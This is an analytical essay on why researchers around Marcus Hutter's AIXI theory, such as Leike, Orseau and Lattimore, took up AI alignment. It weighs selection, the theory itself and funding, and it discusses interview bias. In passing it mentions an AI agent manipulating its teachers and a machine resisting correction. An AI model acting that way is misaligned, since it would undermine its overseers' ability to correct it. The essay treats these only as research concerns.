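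Only four people have a recorded date for their first concern, and Leike is the only one whose date comes before he took up the theory. The other three cases suggest that the theory created the concern, but a recorded date is only the latest point at which the concern could have begun. Legg or Orseau may have worried for years before anyone recorded it.

Orseau's row also depends on whether his 2011 paper with Mark Ring on the delusion box counts as safety research. The table leaves it out because Ring and Orseau were mainly asking which kind of agent would be a good basis for AGI. If it does count, his safety research is as old as his known work on AIXI, and the order of his papers no longer supports the view that the theory created his concern.

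Leike may differ from Hutter and Legg because he belongs to a later generation. People can choose a theory out of concern about AI only if they are already worried, and in the 1990s few people were. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, MIRI's forerunner, in 2000 to build safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. Hutter proposed AIXI that same year, and Legg had studied Solomonoff's theory since the mid-1990s, so the institute's warnings can't have drawn either of them to the subject. When Leike was looking for a career in 2012, he could read about the danger online.

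Leike could also read about advanced AI in mathematical terms. According to the same history, Yudkowsky shifted writing on the subject towards decision theory and mathematics. A student who had learned to think about the danger this way would find AIXI familiar, since it is decision theory with a universal prior. This makes it more plausible that concerned people in Leike's generation chose the theory, although he doesn't say whether Yudkowsky's writing led him to Hutter.

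Hutter is a useful case because he built the theory himself instead of joining someone else's school. His early warning that teachers could be manipulated came from thinking about AIXI. So a theory can create concern, at least in the sense that working on it can lead its author to notice a danger. But he didn't publish on safety until thirteen years later.

### The same theory without the same result

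The theory alone does not seem to have led people to alignment research. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group in which Hutter developed much of it, thought that attempts to make all advanced machines friendly were doomed. Someone who expects the danger but thinks nothing can be done about it has little reason to write alignment papers. Leike, by contrast, told TIME that "so much is still up in the air" and that people have a lot of influence over what happens. On this evidence, belief that the problem can be solved matters at least as much as belief in AIXI.

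Lattimore, another of Hutter's doctoral students, is harder to explain by either his training or his surroundings. In his thesis, Leike thanks Lattimore for numerous explanations. In 2016 Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as possible in very general environments. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied threats to humanity's survival, lists the paper among its publications. Lattimore worked with the same theory and some of the same co-authors as Leike, and eventually for the same employer, but he made his name in bandit theory.

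Defenders of selection could reply that Lattimore wasn't worried when he arrived in Canberra. Perhaps he wasn't, but they would need a statement from the time to show it. If they infer his early beliefs from his later career, selection explains nothing, because the same reasoning would make it fit every possible case. Anyone who went into alignment would be counted as worried from the start, and anyone who didn't would be counted as unworried.

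His case does rule out the strong versions of the other two explanations, because several years of working on AIXI, even alongside people who care about safety, do not reliably make someone an alignment researcher. A weaker version of either could still be true, for example if the theory or the colleagues lead one student in five into alignment research.

### Workshops, travel money and jobs

Leike's thesis lists DeepMind, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute among those who paid for his travel. After Canberra he spent about six months at the Oxford institute, which he chose because he still wanted to do theory. Csaba Szepesvári and the University of Alberta, the other school in this comparison, also hosted him for three months.

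The support soon reached younger students. In his thesis, Aslanides (2017) names Hutter and Leike as his two supervisors for research he did in Canberra in 2016, and gives Leike's address as the Future of Humanity Institute. Aslanides signed the thesis a month before Leike signed his own doctoral thesis. A newcomer to AIXI that year could therefore have a supervisor from an institute devoted to humanity's survival while studying at the Australian National University.

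DeepMind then offered safety jobs. When Leike applied, its technical safety team was still so small that all three founders interviewed him. The timing fits the surroundings explanation well, because the group in Canberra published its first cluster of safety papers in 2016, just as these jobs were becoming available. A student who had proved a theorem about reward had a good reason to ask what it implied for safety.

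Yet the same interview contains the best argument against attributing too much to surroundings. In 2018 Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind would love to hire more people for safety, but too few had both a doctorate in machine learning and enthusiasm for the problem. He thought the field lacked people far more than it lacked money. If good jobs were enough to create concern, the shortage should have ended quickly, since machine learning had plenty of ambitious graduates. The jobs had the most effect on people who were already interested, as Hutter's students were unusually likely to be.

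People's surroundings may explain when they worked on safety better than why they cared about it. Leike cared about safety in 2012, when a student could find few jobs working on it, and wrote about it in 2017, when he was paid to. Everitt may have needed both the workshop and the colleagues before he began.

### Turning a worry into a theorem

Even where AIXI didn't create the concern, it gave people a formal way to work on it. A student who fears that a clever machine might resist correction can't easily write a thesis on that fear alone, but can define an agent, define how it values a changed version of itself, and prove whether it keeps its goals. The student can then publish the result at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and other researchers can check it.

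Wyeth sees a similar advantage. AIXI pursues a reward signal and nothing else, so "it is very hard to deceive oneself that AIXI is friendly". Its universal prior is also so rich that people can imagine how AIXI might defeat them. He says the theory makes the danger "rather obvious" and lets researchers state the usual arguments more formally, but he calls this obviousness only a superficial point in the theory's favour. It is superficial because a model can make a danger obvious without showing that it is likely, and a model in which every agent was kind would make safety just as obvious.

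This advantage also affects how we should read the evidence. Suppose two students are equally worried, one in Canberra and one in Edmonton. The first works on agents that are perfect by definition, so the question of what they would do to people comes up at once and has a precise answer. The second works on agents that forget what they have learned. The first will probably publish more on safety, and anyone who measures concern by counting papers will conclude that the first is more worried. Part of the apparent difference in concern between the schools may arise in this way.

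This precision had drawbacks for Leike, who told the Future of Life Institute that he had made the mistake of getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper on AIXI but carry over less well to real systems. He also found theory of little help with deep reinforcement learning, because guarantees that hold for small tables of values can fail once a program has to estimate the values, even in a world with two states. Concerns expressed as theorems about AIXI were easy to publish but hard to use, and he came to think that people who work on alignment should be part of the project that builds AGI. Although AIXI got him into the field, he had to move on from AIXI to do the work he is best known for.

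### Who gets asked

Most first-hand accounts of these careers exist because somebody thought a researcher was worth interviewing. In a letter reproduced by Gyrodiot, Alexander Kruel asked each recipient for an opinion on AI risk "as a noted expert". He wanted to know how academics saw the risk, so it made sense to ask people who were already established rather than new doctoral students. Legg, for example, had already co-founded DeepMind when he answered. Kruel also raised human extinction in his questions, so the answers show what people thought when asked, not whether they had already been thinking about it.

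The choice of interviewers also affects the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, MIRI and 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation for which Wiblin and Harris interviewed Leike, all regard advanced AI as a serious danger. Their guests tend to be people who work on that danger, and a guest with a safety post has some reason to remember an early interest in safety and forget a year of indifference. Students who tried AIXI and felt no alarm aren't invited. Wyeth makes a related admission about machine-learning researchers who like AIXI. He can easily name the successful ones, but researchers who never took an interest are harder to notice.

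Interviewing only people who went into alignment can be misleading. Suppose 20 students work on AIXI and two of them arrive worried. Both go into alignment, and the theory persuades four of the other 18 to join them. An interviewer who talks to these six will hear four credit AIXI, and may conclude that the theory is very persuasive, although it failed to persuade 14 of the 18. Now suppose that six arrive worried and the theory persuades nobody. All six will describe an early concern, which suggests that worried people chose AIXI. But if six in every 20 robotics students also arrive worried, AIXI attracted worried people no more than robotics did.

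In both cases the missing evidence is about people who never became alignment researchers. Teachers could collect it by asking students how dangerous they expect advanced AI to be, before and after a course on universal AI. If students in an ordinary reinforcement learning course answered the same questions, comparing the two classes' first answers would test whether concerned people choose the theory, and comparing how much their answers changed would test whether the theory creates concern. AIXI Labs would be a poor place to try this, because people who apply to an organisation named after extinction risk have mostly decided already how dangerous they think AI is.
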